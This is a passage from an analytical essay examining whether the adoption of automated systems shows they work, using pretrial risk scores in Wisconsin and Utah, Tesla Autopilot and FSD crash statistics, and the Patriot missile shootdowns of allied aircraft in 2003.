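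These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them mainly as a demonstration of their method. They also looked for cases in which showing judges the PSA would help, and found it worth showing only when a defendant had high scores for both missing court and committing a new crime, as well as the flag for violence. Showing the PSA only in those cases would prevent only about one mistake in every 100 decisions, compared with never showing it.

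### The same score in Utah

A second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, has begun to produce results. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests there. Utah judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing, so the researchers could read everything the judges had read.

In Utah, the judges were much harsher than the PSA. When they could not see the PSA, they set cash bail in 52.7% of all cases despite its recommendation to release. When they could see it, this fell to 46.1%, and the share of defendants released without cash bail rose from about 18% to 24%.

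The same formula was harsher than the judges in Wisconsin and more lenient than those in Utah, partly because each place has its own rules for turning scores into recommendations. Adopting the PSA therefore means something different in each county, and a good result in one is weak evidence of what to expect in another.

It isn't yet clear whether the extra releases in Utah were good decisions. Among people released on their own recognisance in line with the PSA's advice, 9.8% were arrested again within two years when the judge had not seen the PSA, compared with 11.8% when the judge had seen it. The higher rate may reflect the extra releases, since judges who release more people will usually release some riskier ones. Imai and colleagues warn that these raw figures can't show whether the PSA improved decisions.

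### Better predictions and better decisions

A risk score predicts what will happen if the court releases someone without bail. A judge also needs to know how much bail or detention would change the outcome. Suppose that in one group of 100 defendants, 40 would fail without bail and 38 with it, while in a second group of 100, 25 would fail without bail and 5 with it. A perfectly accurate score ranks the first group as riskier. A court that uses the score to choose which group gets bail will therefore prevent two failures, when it could have prevented 20 by setting bail for the second group.

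Imai and colleagues propose scores that account for bail's effect on each defendant. These scores distinguish people who would behave with or without bail, people who would misbehave either way, and people who would behave only with bail. For some defendants, bail might make a new arrest more likely. Today's scores can't separate these groups because they estimate only the risk without bail. *Triage Score* sets out how to evaluate decisions on this basis but doesn't build a new score for any court.

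This is one reason a formula can predict better than a judge without improving the court's decisions. Another is that someone has to choose the score at which the recommendation changes from release to bail. In Dane County, that choice may have mattered more than the quality of the predictions. Judges also have to follow the score when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did this badly.

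The case for scores is still serious. Judges make predictable mistakes, and the mid-Atlantic score was simple, in daily use and apparently better than nine out of ten of the judges who overruled it. A county can also change a badly chosen threshold in an afternoon, much more easily than it can change the habits of 25 judges. If the New York estimates are even half right, a good score that judges followed could keep thousands of people out of jail.

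But a county that adopts a score usually can't know whether the score is good. It sees only what happens to the people its judges release, and their failure rate can fall because the score is better or because it is harsher and more people are detained. Such a county would adopt good and bad scores at similar rates, so its decision has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The PSA's use in dozens of jurisdictions therefore adds little evidence unless some of them ran a trial first.

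## Whether adopters can tell: crash figures for Tesla's Autopilot

The errors in the crash figures for Tesla's Autopilot have mostly been in the denominator, the number of miles driven. Crashes themselves are hard to miss, whereas a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done. It should therefore be easier to tell whether a car that steers itself crashes less often than a human driver.

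Drivers can't tell from their own experience whether Autopilot makes them safer, because major collisions are too rare. Tesla says that owners driving newer cars by hand have one every 2.2 million miles, counting a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or a similar restraint (Teslarati, 2026). At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have one about every 180 years. Owners therefore have to rely on rates that Tesla or a regulator calculates.

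### Driver assistance and driverless cars

A driverless car, such as a Waymo taxi, has nobody at the wheel, so its crash rate measures the machine's driving. Autopilot is a "Level 2" driver-assistance system, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a person stays in charge, watching the road and taking over when necessary.

*Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the two parts of Autopilot. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows down to keep its distance from the car ahead. Autosteer detects lane markings and nearby vehicles and keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's more advanced product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also changes lanes, turns at junctions and handles traffic lights. Both are Level 2 systems, despite FSD's name.

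The right human baseline for either product is the crash rate of similar drivers in similar Teslas with the feature switched off. That comparison measures how safely the driver and the feature work together, not how safely the car drives on its own.

### The 40% claim

In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA investigated and found no defect, and it reported in January 2017 that the crash rate of Teslas had fallen by almost 40% after they received Autosteer. According to Claims Journal, Tesla later cited this finding publicly, including after another driver died using Autopilot in California.

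The agency did not publish the crash or mileage figures behind its claim. Quality Control Systems, a small data analysis company in Maryland, asked for them in February 2017. The agency refused because it thought releasing them would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". Quality Control Systems sued, and the government released the data in November 2018, after the court issued an opinion against the agency.

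Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) reconstructs the calculation. The 43,781 cars had 86 airbag deployments in 64.8 million miles before they received Autosteer, and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards:

> Before: 86 / 64.8 = 1.33 deployments per million miles
>
> After: 192 / 235.9 = 0.81 deployments per million miles

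The second rate is 39% lower than the first. The division is correct, but the 64.8 million miles exclude some of the miles the cars drove before they had Autosteer.

### The missing miles

The agency needed to know a car's mileage when Tesla installed Autosteer so that it could divide the car's miles into "before" and "after". Tesla instead supplied two odometer readings, the last before installation and the first after it. The two readings were identical, and therefore gave the exact mileage at installation, for only 5,714 cars, or 13%.

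Suppose a car's last mileage reading before installation was 2,000 and its first reading afterward was 9,000. The agency would have counted the first 2,000 miles as "before" and the miles beyond 9,000 as "after", dropping the 7,000 in between. Dropping miles makes a crash rate too high, and the effect is largest when few miles remain. Some cars had no reading before installation, so the agency counted no "before" miles for them.

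| Readings available | Cars | Deployments before | Million miles before | Deployments after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical readings | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later reading | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

The table leaves out 135 cars with other faults in their records, but these cars hardly affect the result. The agency assumed that the cars in the last row came with Autosteer, yet it counted airbag deployments in three of them as happening "before" Autosteer.

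The last two rows contribute 18 crashes but no miles to the "before" rate. If we leave out those two groups of cars, the rates become 1.05 before and 0.94 after, and the fall shrinks from 39% to 11%.

Even the 11% depends on the cars in the second row, for which the agency left about 58 million miles out of its calculation. Their crash rate rose from 0.45 to 0.71 if they drove all of those miles before they had Autosteer, and fell from 1.59 to 0.37 if they drove all of them afterwards. The records for these cars are therefore compatible with anything from a 60% rise to a 77% fall. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that most of the omitted miles belonged to cars with very few counted "before" miles, which suggests that the agency's "before" rate was much too high.

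### Why the complete records don't show harm

For the 5,714 cars with exact records, the rate rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 airbag deployments per million miles. This increase doesn't establish that Autosteer made driving more dangerous, either.

All the cars in the data eventually received Autopilot. If a crash destroyed a car before then, neither the car nor its crash entered the data. This makes the "before" rate too low. Of the 86 cars that had an airbag deployment before Autosteer, 83 were still in use afterwards, which is what we would expect if the wrecked ones were missing.

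The number of airbag deployments is also small. If deployments are independent events, the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 4% to 143%. The 5,714 cars were not a random sample, and nobody has explained why their records were complete. Oddly, cars that covered more miles were less likely to have a deployment. Quality Control Systems wrote that it could not judge how trustworthy the data were.

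The comparison is also biased in Autosteer's favour because some of the "before" miles were driven without automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, which Tesla switched on before it released Autosteer. These features might have caused part of any real fall in crashes. The agency could have checked this by looking at the same models without Autopilot over the same period, but it had asked Tesla only about cars with Autopilot.

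Tesla replied that the analysis covered only about 1% of the miles its cars had by then driven on Autopilot. That is a good reason to want newer data, but it doesn't support the 40% claim, which came from the same records. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Claims Journal that an overworked agency had done "a back of the envelope calculation" that became more important than anyone intended.

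### Installed and in use

Even with perfect mileage records, the agency's figure would not have been a crash rate for Autosteer. The agency noted in a footnote to its report that the rates covered all miles and were "not limited to actual Autopilot use", so the "after" miles include every mile owners drove by hand.

Suppose owners used Autosteer for a fifth of their driving, and a fifth of their crashes would otherwise have happened during that driving. If Autosteer prevented all of those crashes, the overall crash rate would fall by 20%. For the rate to fall by 40%, Autosteer would have to prevent all crashes in twice as much driving, or somehow make people safer when it was off. In May 2018, the agency called its comparison "cursory" and said it had not assessed whether Autosteer worked or whether it was on at the time of the crashes.

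A rate for cars with the feature installed can still show whether buying the feature changes an owner's overall risk. Insurance claims provide such a rate. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurers' research group, reported in 2018 that Tesla Model S cars with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer collision claims, which cover damage to the owner's own car. It found no statistically significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

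The insurance result suggests a modest benefit, and it is better evidence than the 40% claim because it doesn't depend on Tesla's odometer readings. Injury claims are rarer than repair claims, so the study could have missed a real reduction in injuries. Owners who choose Autopilot may also drive differently from those who don't.

### Easier miles

In 2018, Tesla began publishing crash rates for miles driven with Autopilot on. For the last quarter of that year, it reported one crash every 2.9 million miles with Autopilot on and one every 1.6 million miles without it. These figures distinguish using Autopilot from having it installed, but they have a new problem because drivers choose where to use it.

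Even if Autopilot had no effect on safety, it could appear to make driving almost twice as safe, which is about the advantage Tesla reported. For example, drivers might have 0.2 crashes per million miles on highways and 0.8 in towns, whether Autopilot is on or off. If half of the miles they drive by hand are on highways, they have 0.5 crashes per million miles by hand. If 90% of their Autopilot miles are on highways, they have only 0.26 crashes per million miles with Autopilot.

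Comparing Autopilot with all American driving also means comparing newer cars with older ones. Teslas are 4.1 years old on average, while all US vehicles average 12.8 years, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted in Carrier Management (2026). Most manufacturers have recently added safety features such as automatic emergency braking, so a new car of almost any make should have a lower crash rate than the national average.

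Drivers who take over before a crash also make the figures harder to interpret. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before impact. If a driver sees the car heading into danger, takes the wheel and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts that as a crash by a human. The federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds, which would include this crash but also some unrelated to the system.

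When the driver takes over and avoids a crash, no crash appears in the figures. The figures are therefore a fair measure of the driver and FSD together, but they are misleading if Tesla's executives use them to argue that the car is nearly ready to drive itself.

### The investigation into drivers' attention

NHTSA began a second investigation of Autopilot in 2021, after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes its findings from 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The investigators set aside about half because data were lacking, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was irrelevant for some other reason.

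That left 467 crashes. In 211, the Tesla hit something in its path. In 145, it left the road after losing traction, for instance on a wet surface. In the other 111, the driver had apparently turned Autosteer off by accident when moving the wheel, and the car drifted out of its lane with cruise control still on.

For 109 of the crashes into something ahead, the investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the danger. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 where it was at least ten. In 82% of the 135 incidents for which they examined the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

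The drivers had nevertheless satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. The agency found that these checks were weaker than other manufacturers', while Tesla's system was easy to switch on and did more of the driving. Autosteer also resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering, and then switched itself off. The other systems the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed. Tesla's design did little to keep drivers alert.

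The investigation linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of Autopilot. But it started from crashes rather than miles driven, and drivers without Autopilot also fail to look at the road, so it can't show whether the same people would have crashed more or less often without the system.

Even the count of crashes was incomplete. The automatic reports Tesla received were mostly of crashes that had set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes reported to American police. Tesla could also miss a severe crash if the impact destroyed the car's antenna.

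In December 2023, Tesla recalled all of its roughly two million American cars with Autopilot. It accepted that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and sent out a software update with stronger warnings. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that almost 99% of the cars had received the update by January 2026.

NHTSA soon doubted that the update was enough. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), the agency covered the camera that watches the driver and found that the update had not changed when the warnings began. In May 2026, Carrier Management reported that the inquiry was still open.

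A system can lower the overall crash rate and still have a dangerous defect, so the recall doesn't prove that Autopilot is worse than an unaided driver. Autopilot's use in two million cars also doesn't show that Tesla had found every such defect before selling it.

### Tesla's newest figures

Tesla now publishes separate figures for FSD. In early 2026 it reported one major collision every 5.3 million miles with FSD on, compared with one every 2.2 million when people drove its newer cars manually. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) also gives rates of one every 855,000 miles or so for older Teslas without features such as automatic braking, and about one every 660,000 miles for the US average.

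By these figures, FSD is eight times safer than the average American driver, and people who drive newer Teslas by hand are 3.3 times safer than that average. FSD can therefore account for at most a 2.4-fold improvement.

The US average is also a poor match for Tesla's own count. Tesla says it calculates the average by dividing all the miles driven in the country by the number of vehicles in crashes after which at least one car needed towing. Many of those crashes set off no airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, recalculated for Reuters Tesla's earlier claim that its cars went ten times as far between crashes as the average driver's. When he counted only airbag crashes on both sides, the factor fell to about three. Tesla says that the towing data are the closest federal match for the severity of its major collisions and, correctly, that the most direct comparison is with its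 own cars.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, makes that comparison in more detail. It covers major collisions in North America from January to October 2025 and groups them by four types of road. Of these, arterials are main roads, urban collectors are busy streets within towns, and local access roads are mostly residential.

| Road | Share of miles by hand | Share of miles with FSD | Major collisions per million miles by hand | Major collisions per million miles with FSD |
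|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 46% | 63% | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Arterial | 10% | 11% | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Urban collector | 33% | 22% | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Local access | 11% | 4% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Over all roads, the rate is 0.51 by hand and 0.20 with FSD, which is 61% lower. If people driving by hand had used the same mix of roads as FSD, their rate would have been 0.39. FSD's rate is 49% lower than that, so the choice of roads explains more than a third of the original gap.

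A difference of 49% is still large, and with 382 major collisions in the FSD group it isn't due to chance. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, helped audit the counts. This is much better evidence than the agency had in 2017. But Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvres, and that its results do not estimate cause and effect. It also limited the FSD group to cars with one generation of its computer, and its definition of the hand-driven group includes no such limit.

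On highways, drivers' choices about when to use FSD could in principle explain the whole difference. Suppose a quarter of manually driven highway miles are hard, in fog or heavy traffic, and have 0.55 major collisions per million miles, while the rest are easy and have 0.10. The average is then 0.21, as in the table. If only 4% of FSD miles were hard, its rate would be 0.12 even if FSD prevented no collisions.

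If easier driving alone explained FSD's lower crash rate, drivers would have to almost never use it on difficult miles, so FSD probably does prevent some collisions. But Reuters cites research that motorists often switch such systems off in complicated traffic, and nobody outside Tesla can check how often FSD drivers do this.

In *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the figures Tesla published in November 2025. He thought a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than driving by hand. The European evidence addresses some of his criticisms by using four types of road and comparing Teslas with other Teslas. It doesn't address his criticisms that drivers use FSD on easier miles and that some of the worst crashes never reach Tesla's records.

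Tesla has since released results from five European countries that have approved FSD. EVwire (2026) reports no highway collisions in 26 million miles with FSD between 10 April and 26 July 2026, and 88 in 266.8 million miles driven manually. If FSD made no difference, we would expect between eight and nine collisions in the FSD miles, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 5,000. According to zecar, both counts begin on the date each country approved FSD, which rules out differences between countries and seasons as the main explanation, but the miles driven with FSD may still have been easier.

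Poor comparisons can also make Tesla look worse than it is. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles, or about once every 57,000 miles. Tesla's figure for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis seemed to crash four times as often. But Tesla counts a minor collision only if the impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h, and some of the 14 crashes may have been gentler than that.

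### Regulators still need the miles

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, covering 2.88 million cars, into traffic violations by FSD. According to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the agency had 58 reports of violations such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. The reports included 14 crashes, which injured 23 people.

A separate investigation concerned glare, fog and dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD had failed to detect that its cameras' visibility was reduced, or had warned the driver only just before impact. The agency believed these crashes might have been underreported because of limits in Tesla's data. In March 2026 it moved the investigation to a more advanced stage.

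Hill and Parkinson (2026) found three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was engaged, in federal filings that November that had details blacked out. Reports like these can reveal a defect, but they can't show whether FSD is safer than human drivers, because federal rules don't require manufacturers to report how far their cars have driven. Two senators complained to the agency about this omission in a letter that the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published in June.

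The following month, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) required Tesla to provide the missing mileage figures for each month since July 2024, separated into miles driven with FSD, with Autopilot, with cruise control alone and by hand. The agency could use those figures to calculate a crash rate for each way of driving, but it would still need to know the roads and the weather to compare the rates fairly.

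## Whether the system tested is the system used: the Patriot missile in 2003

The third premise, that the system tested is the system used, can be false even when an army tests its weapons carefully, because the targets, surroundings or crews may later change.

Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews mistakenly shot down two allied aircraft with it, killing three airmen. By then the Army had owned Patriot for almost 20 years, during which it had given the system a new main task, let it run more automatically and cut crew training.

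### How a Patriot battery fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station, where soldiers follow events on a screen. The radar covers one sector of the sky, and a computer turns its readings into tracks, each recording one object's position, speed and heading. The computer compares each track with stored descriptions of aircraft and missiles to label the object. The battery also sends a coded radio signal, known as "identification friend or foe" (IFF), and equipment on friendly aircraft should reply automatically. An object that doesn't reply could be an enemy or a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed.

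The U.S. Army's 1987 manual describes Patriot as the first "fully automated" American air defence weapon, but crews could choose how much to leave to the computer. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator consents, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator who hesitates may therefore let a real missile through in semi-automatic mode or kill a friendly pilot in automatic mode. In either mode, the operator can abort the Patriot missile in flight.

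### From nuclear war to Scuds

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system with a very different job. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, heard this from one of the manufacturer's engineers. The United States deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles. Once someone gave it permission to start, the computer did nearly everything else. This was reasonable for a system that would fire only in a nuclear war. It would intercept missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to hit, and a missed warhead could destroy a city.

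Patriot works much lower, among friendly jets and helicopters, where objects are far easier to confuse. Hawley calls its logic "brittle", meaning it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Automatic mode also gave operators few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it.

The Army understood some of this at first. Before Patriot entered service in 1984, Hawley took part in studies whose results suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. In its early guidance, the Army told crews not to use the mode. It stayed in the software because it already existed and might have been useful in some Cold War emergencies.

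From 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot so that it could also intercept short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scuds, which arrived too fast for semi-automatic mode. Hawley writes that the Army left that war very pleased with Patriot and came to rely on automatic mode. No Patriot had shot down an allied aircraft, although he mentions anecdotal reports of close calls.

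Even a perfect record against Scuds would have shown only that automatic mode could hit Scuds. The record was also much worse than it first seemed. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), the Army initially claimed to have intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, but within about a year it lowered its estimate to 79% of those fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. Critics thought even these figures were too high. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the long public dispute that followed.

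In the same war, crews used Patriot in a way its makers had not expected. *Machine Failing* (Jeffrey Ding, 2024) describes how a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Patriot's software had failed to track the missile because its timing became less precise the longer the computer ran. Technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they hadn't treated it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

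In 1992, Hawley warned the people who developed Patriot and its training that relying on automatic mode would lead to trouble. He explained why in a paper, but nobody acted on it, and the Army later reduced its crews' experience and training. After the 2003 shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is Hawley's own account, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, also concluded that Patriot had run too automatically and that operators needed more control.

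The Army's tests had already revealed part of the problem. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the software misclassified tracks in a series of these tests. The Army didn't fully correct this or teach crews about it. It assumed that operators would notice and compensate for the software's mistakes, but never tested whether they could. The military's encrypted IFF had also performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

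### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to a base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a British board of inquiry's findings on the second aircraft. Ground crew had checked its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches. But the equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.

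As the pilot began to descend from about 18,000 feet, the Tornado's path matched the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The description was very broad because it covered such missiles from all over the world. The board thought it should have covered only the threat from Iraq.

A symbol on a Patriot battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. They sent an encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF, but the battery didn't have the codes for it. The crew also couldn't see much of what else was in the air, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

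The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the board, although Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed their procedures.

By the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves, so a rule that a person must approve every shot would not have saved the Tornado. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

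Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the attack hit a radar but hurt nobody.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each launch.

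On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back from a mission over Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home, he had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns. According to Hawley, radar interference made the Patriot system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Ding explains that when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create such "ghost tracks".

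An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare to fire. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The Patriot missile's seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found White's jet instead, and the Patriot killed him.

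The standby procedure, which was at most ten days old, was supposed to add a human decision, but it also meant that an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different, official account from a summary that US Central Command released. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also detected a missile and judged that the battery itself was the target. These reports made everyone more confident that the jet was a missile, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. Similarly, Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 study that found the operator approved the system's recommendation to fire without independently examining the information.

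Either the staff meant to shoot at a missile that wasn't there, or they fired without meaning to. Hawley led the Army's later study of human performance in the shootdowns, and his team read the inquiry documents, but he published this version 14 years after the event. The public evidence doesn't settle which version is right. In both, people treated a false track as real. The agreement between the two batteries was weak evidence that the track was real, because they used the same kind of radar and software and could make the same mistake, especially if their radars were interfering with each other.

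### Watching for a rare event

In 2004, Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep Patriot crews alert. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Like the safety driver in Uber's test car, the crews were in supervisory control. People struggle to stay alert for long when nothing happens, and someone who has only been watching needs time to understand a sudden emergency. Coalition forces had about 60 Patriot batteries in Iraq and the surrounding region, which engaged nine Iraqi missiles in 30 days. If a different battery handled each one, about 51 never fired at a real missile.

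Trusting the computer was also usually the right decision, and because crews rarely saw it make mistakes, they had little chance to learn when to question it. Their training didn't make up for this. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for consisting of "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if a person is sitting at the controls.

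The Army therefore knew much more about the equipment than about the combination of equipment and crew that it sent to war. Only testing the two together could have shown whether the operators could do what the design required.

### Two engagements out of eleven

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against allied aircraft, so 18% were fratricides. With so few engagements, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2% to 52%. Ding puts the rate at 25% (three of 12), but he includes the F-16 incident, in which the pilot fired rather than the Patriot battery.

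Even a precise percentage would depend heavily on how many missiles the enemy launched. Suppose a system mistakes one friendly flight in 20,500 for a missile, and the crew always fires. In a war with 41,000 friendly flights, it will shoot down two of them. If the enemy also launches nine missiles and the system engages them all, 18% of its engagements are fratricides. If the enemy launches 200, the figure is 1%, even though the system misidentifies friendly aircraft at the same rate.

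The Defense Science Board put the number of coalition aircraft flights during the 30 days at 41,000, or more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. Trusting the software would have made sense under the heavy missile attack that the Army had prepared for. With so few missiles and so many friendly flights, a supposed missile was much more likely to be a friendly aircraft than it would have been in such an attack.

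The fratricide rate per flight was very low, at two in 41,000, or one in 20,500. If shootdowns happen independently, the 95% interval runs from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. Some flights probably never came within range of a battery, so the rate among those that did was probably higher. But one flight could pass through the view of several batteries. The board estimated there could have been millions of such sightings, which would put the rate per sighting at around one in a million or lower.

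None of these figures shows whether Patriot identified aircraft better or worse than people would have. The natural comparison would be with similar crews in the same crowded sky who used the radar but identified aircraft themselves, and nobody has published one.

People made similar mistakes. On 23 March 2003, the day the Tornado was lost, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on US Marines at Nasiriyah. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004), investigators decided the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had. But as with the 2026 shootdowns over Kuwait, we can't calculate an error rate from that incident.

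### A job that people can't do

People can't intercept a ballistic missile without a computer, because they would have to calculate where it will be and launch another missile to that point before it arrives. Patriot stopped eight of the nine Iraqi missiles and probably the ninth, according to the Defense Science Board, which relied on other sensors to confirm the hits. An unaided crew would probably have stopped none, so a system that stopped only two would also have outperformed people.

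The computer also predicted where missiles would land. A US spokesperson told Arms Control Today that batteries did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where those missiles were expected to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).

Identifying aircraft is a different job, and people have ways to do it, such as calling an air controller, checking the planned routes or waiting to see whether an object turns. So Patriot's success against missiles is no evidence that it identifies aircraft better than people do. The adoption inference generally has this problem when a system does several jobs. A buyer may adopt the system because it is far better than people at one job, and outsiders may then assume that it is better at the others too.

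According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, the Army concluded after a review that Patriot had intercepted all nine missiles it engaged and saved "many lives". An analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told SpaceNews that it had probably saved hundreds. Neither report includes a calculation, but it is plausible that Patriot saved many people, since a single Scud killed 28 at Dhahran. If even one of the nine missiles would have hit a similar target, Patriot saved more lives than it took.

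The Army could therefore be right to use Patriot even if the system identified aircraft worse than people would have. But outsiders could learn little about that weakness from public praise for the interceptions. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) noted that the Army had praised Patriot's performance throughout while keeping its investigation into White's death secret.

### Training or software

Hawley puts much of the blame on how the Army trained and supervised its crews, while Ding looks further back, at how the Army bought the software. The Army and its main contractor, Raytheon, developed Patriot in a fixed sequence, writing the requirements, building the system and then testing it with soldiers near the end, when major changes would have been slow and expensive. They left the operators to deal with whatever problems remained.

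Ding doubts that better training would have prevented the shootdowns. With IFF working so badly, even an experienced operator would have had little time or information to overrule the computer.

The British inquiry gives each of them some support. People had set up the software with too broad a description of anti-radiation missiles, and no operator could have rewritten it in a minute. But the inquiry found that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, and a crew with practice at spotting false alarms might have waited. Waiting would have been a serious risk, because a real missile could have hit the battery in the meantime.

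The two explanations are also more similar than they seem, because Hawley himself criticises the fixed sequence of development. Ding relies heavily on Hawley's work, so their agreement on this point isn't independent confirmation. Ding's example of a better method comes from the US evacuation of Kabul in 2021, when Air Force programmers who worked closely with the users of a flight-planning tool fixed a serious fault within 12 hours. This is encouraging, but planning flights is much easier than identifying aircraft as friend or foe, and Ding acknowledges that the benefits were limited to one mission.

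An administrative problem helps connect the two explanations. Hawley reports that when tests showed crews couldn't manage the software, officials often called this a training issue and promised to deal with it later. The Army's evaluators could require the people responsible for equipment to produce a plan for fixing it, but they couldn't require the same of the commands responsible for training. So the developers could pass a problem to the trainers, who didn't have to solve it.

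### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask, and Hawley writes that the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The batteries faced no more missiles.

The Army later accepted that the system could be wrong. It increased oversight of decisions to fire and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. It also replaced the standby procedure with a setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents a battery from firing until an operator explicitly consents (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

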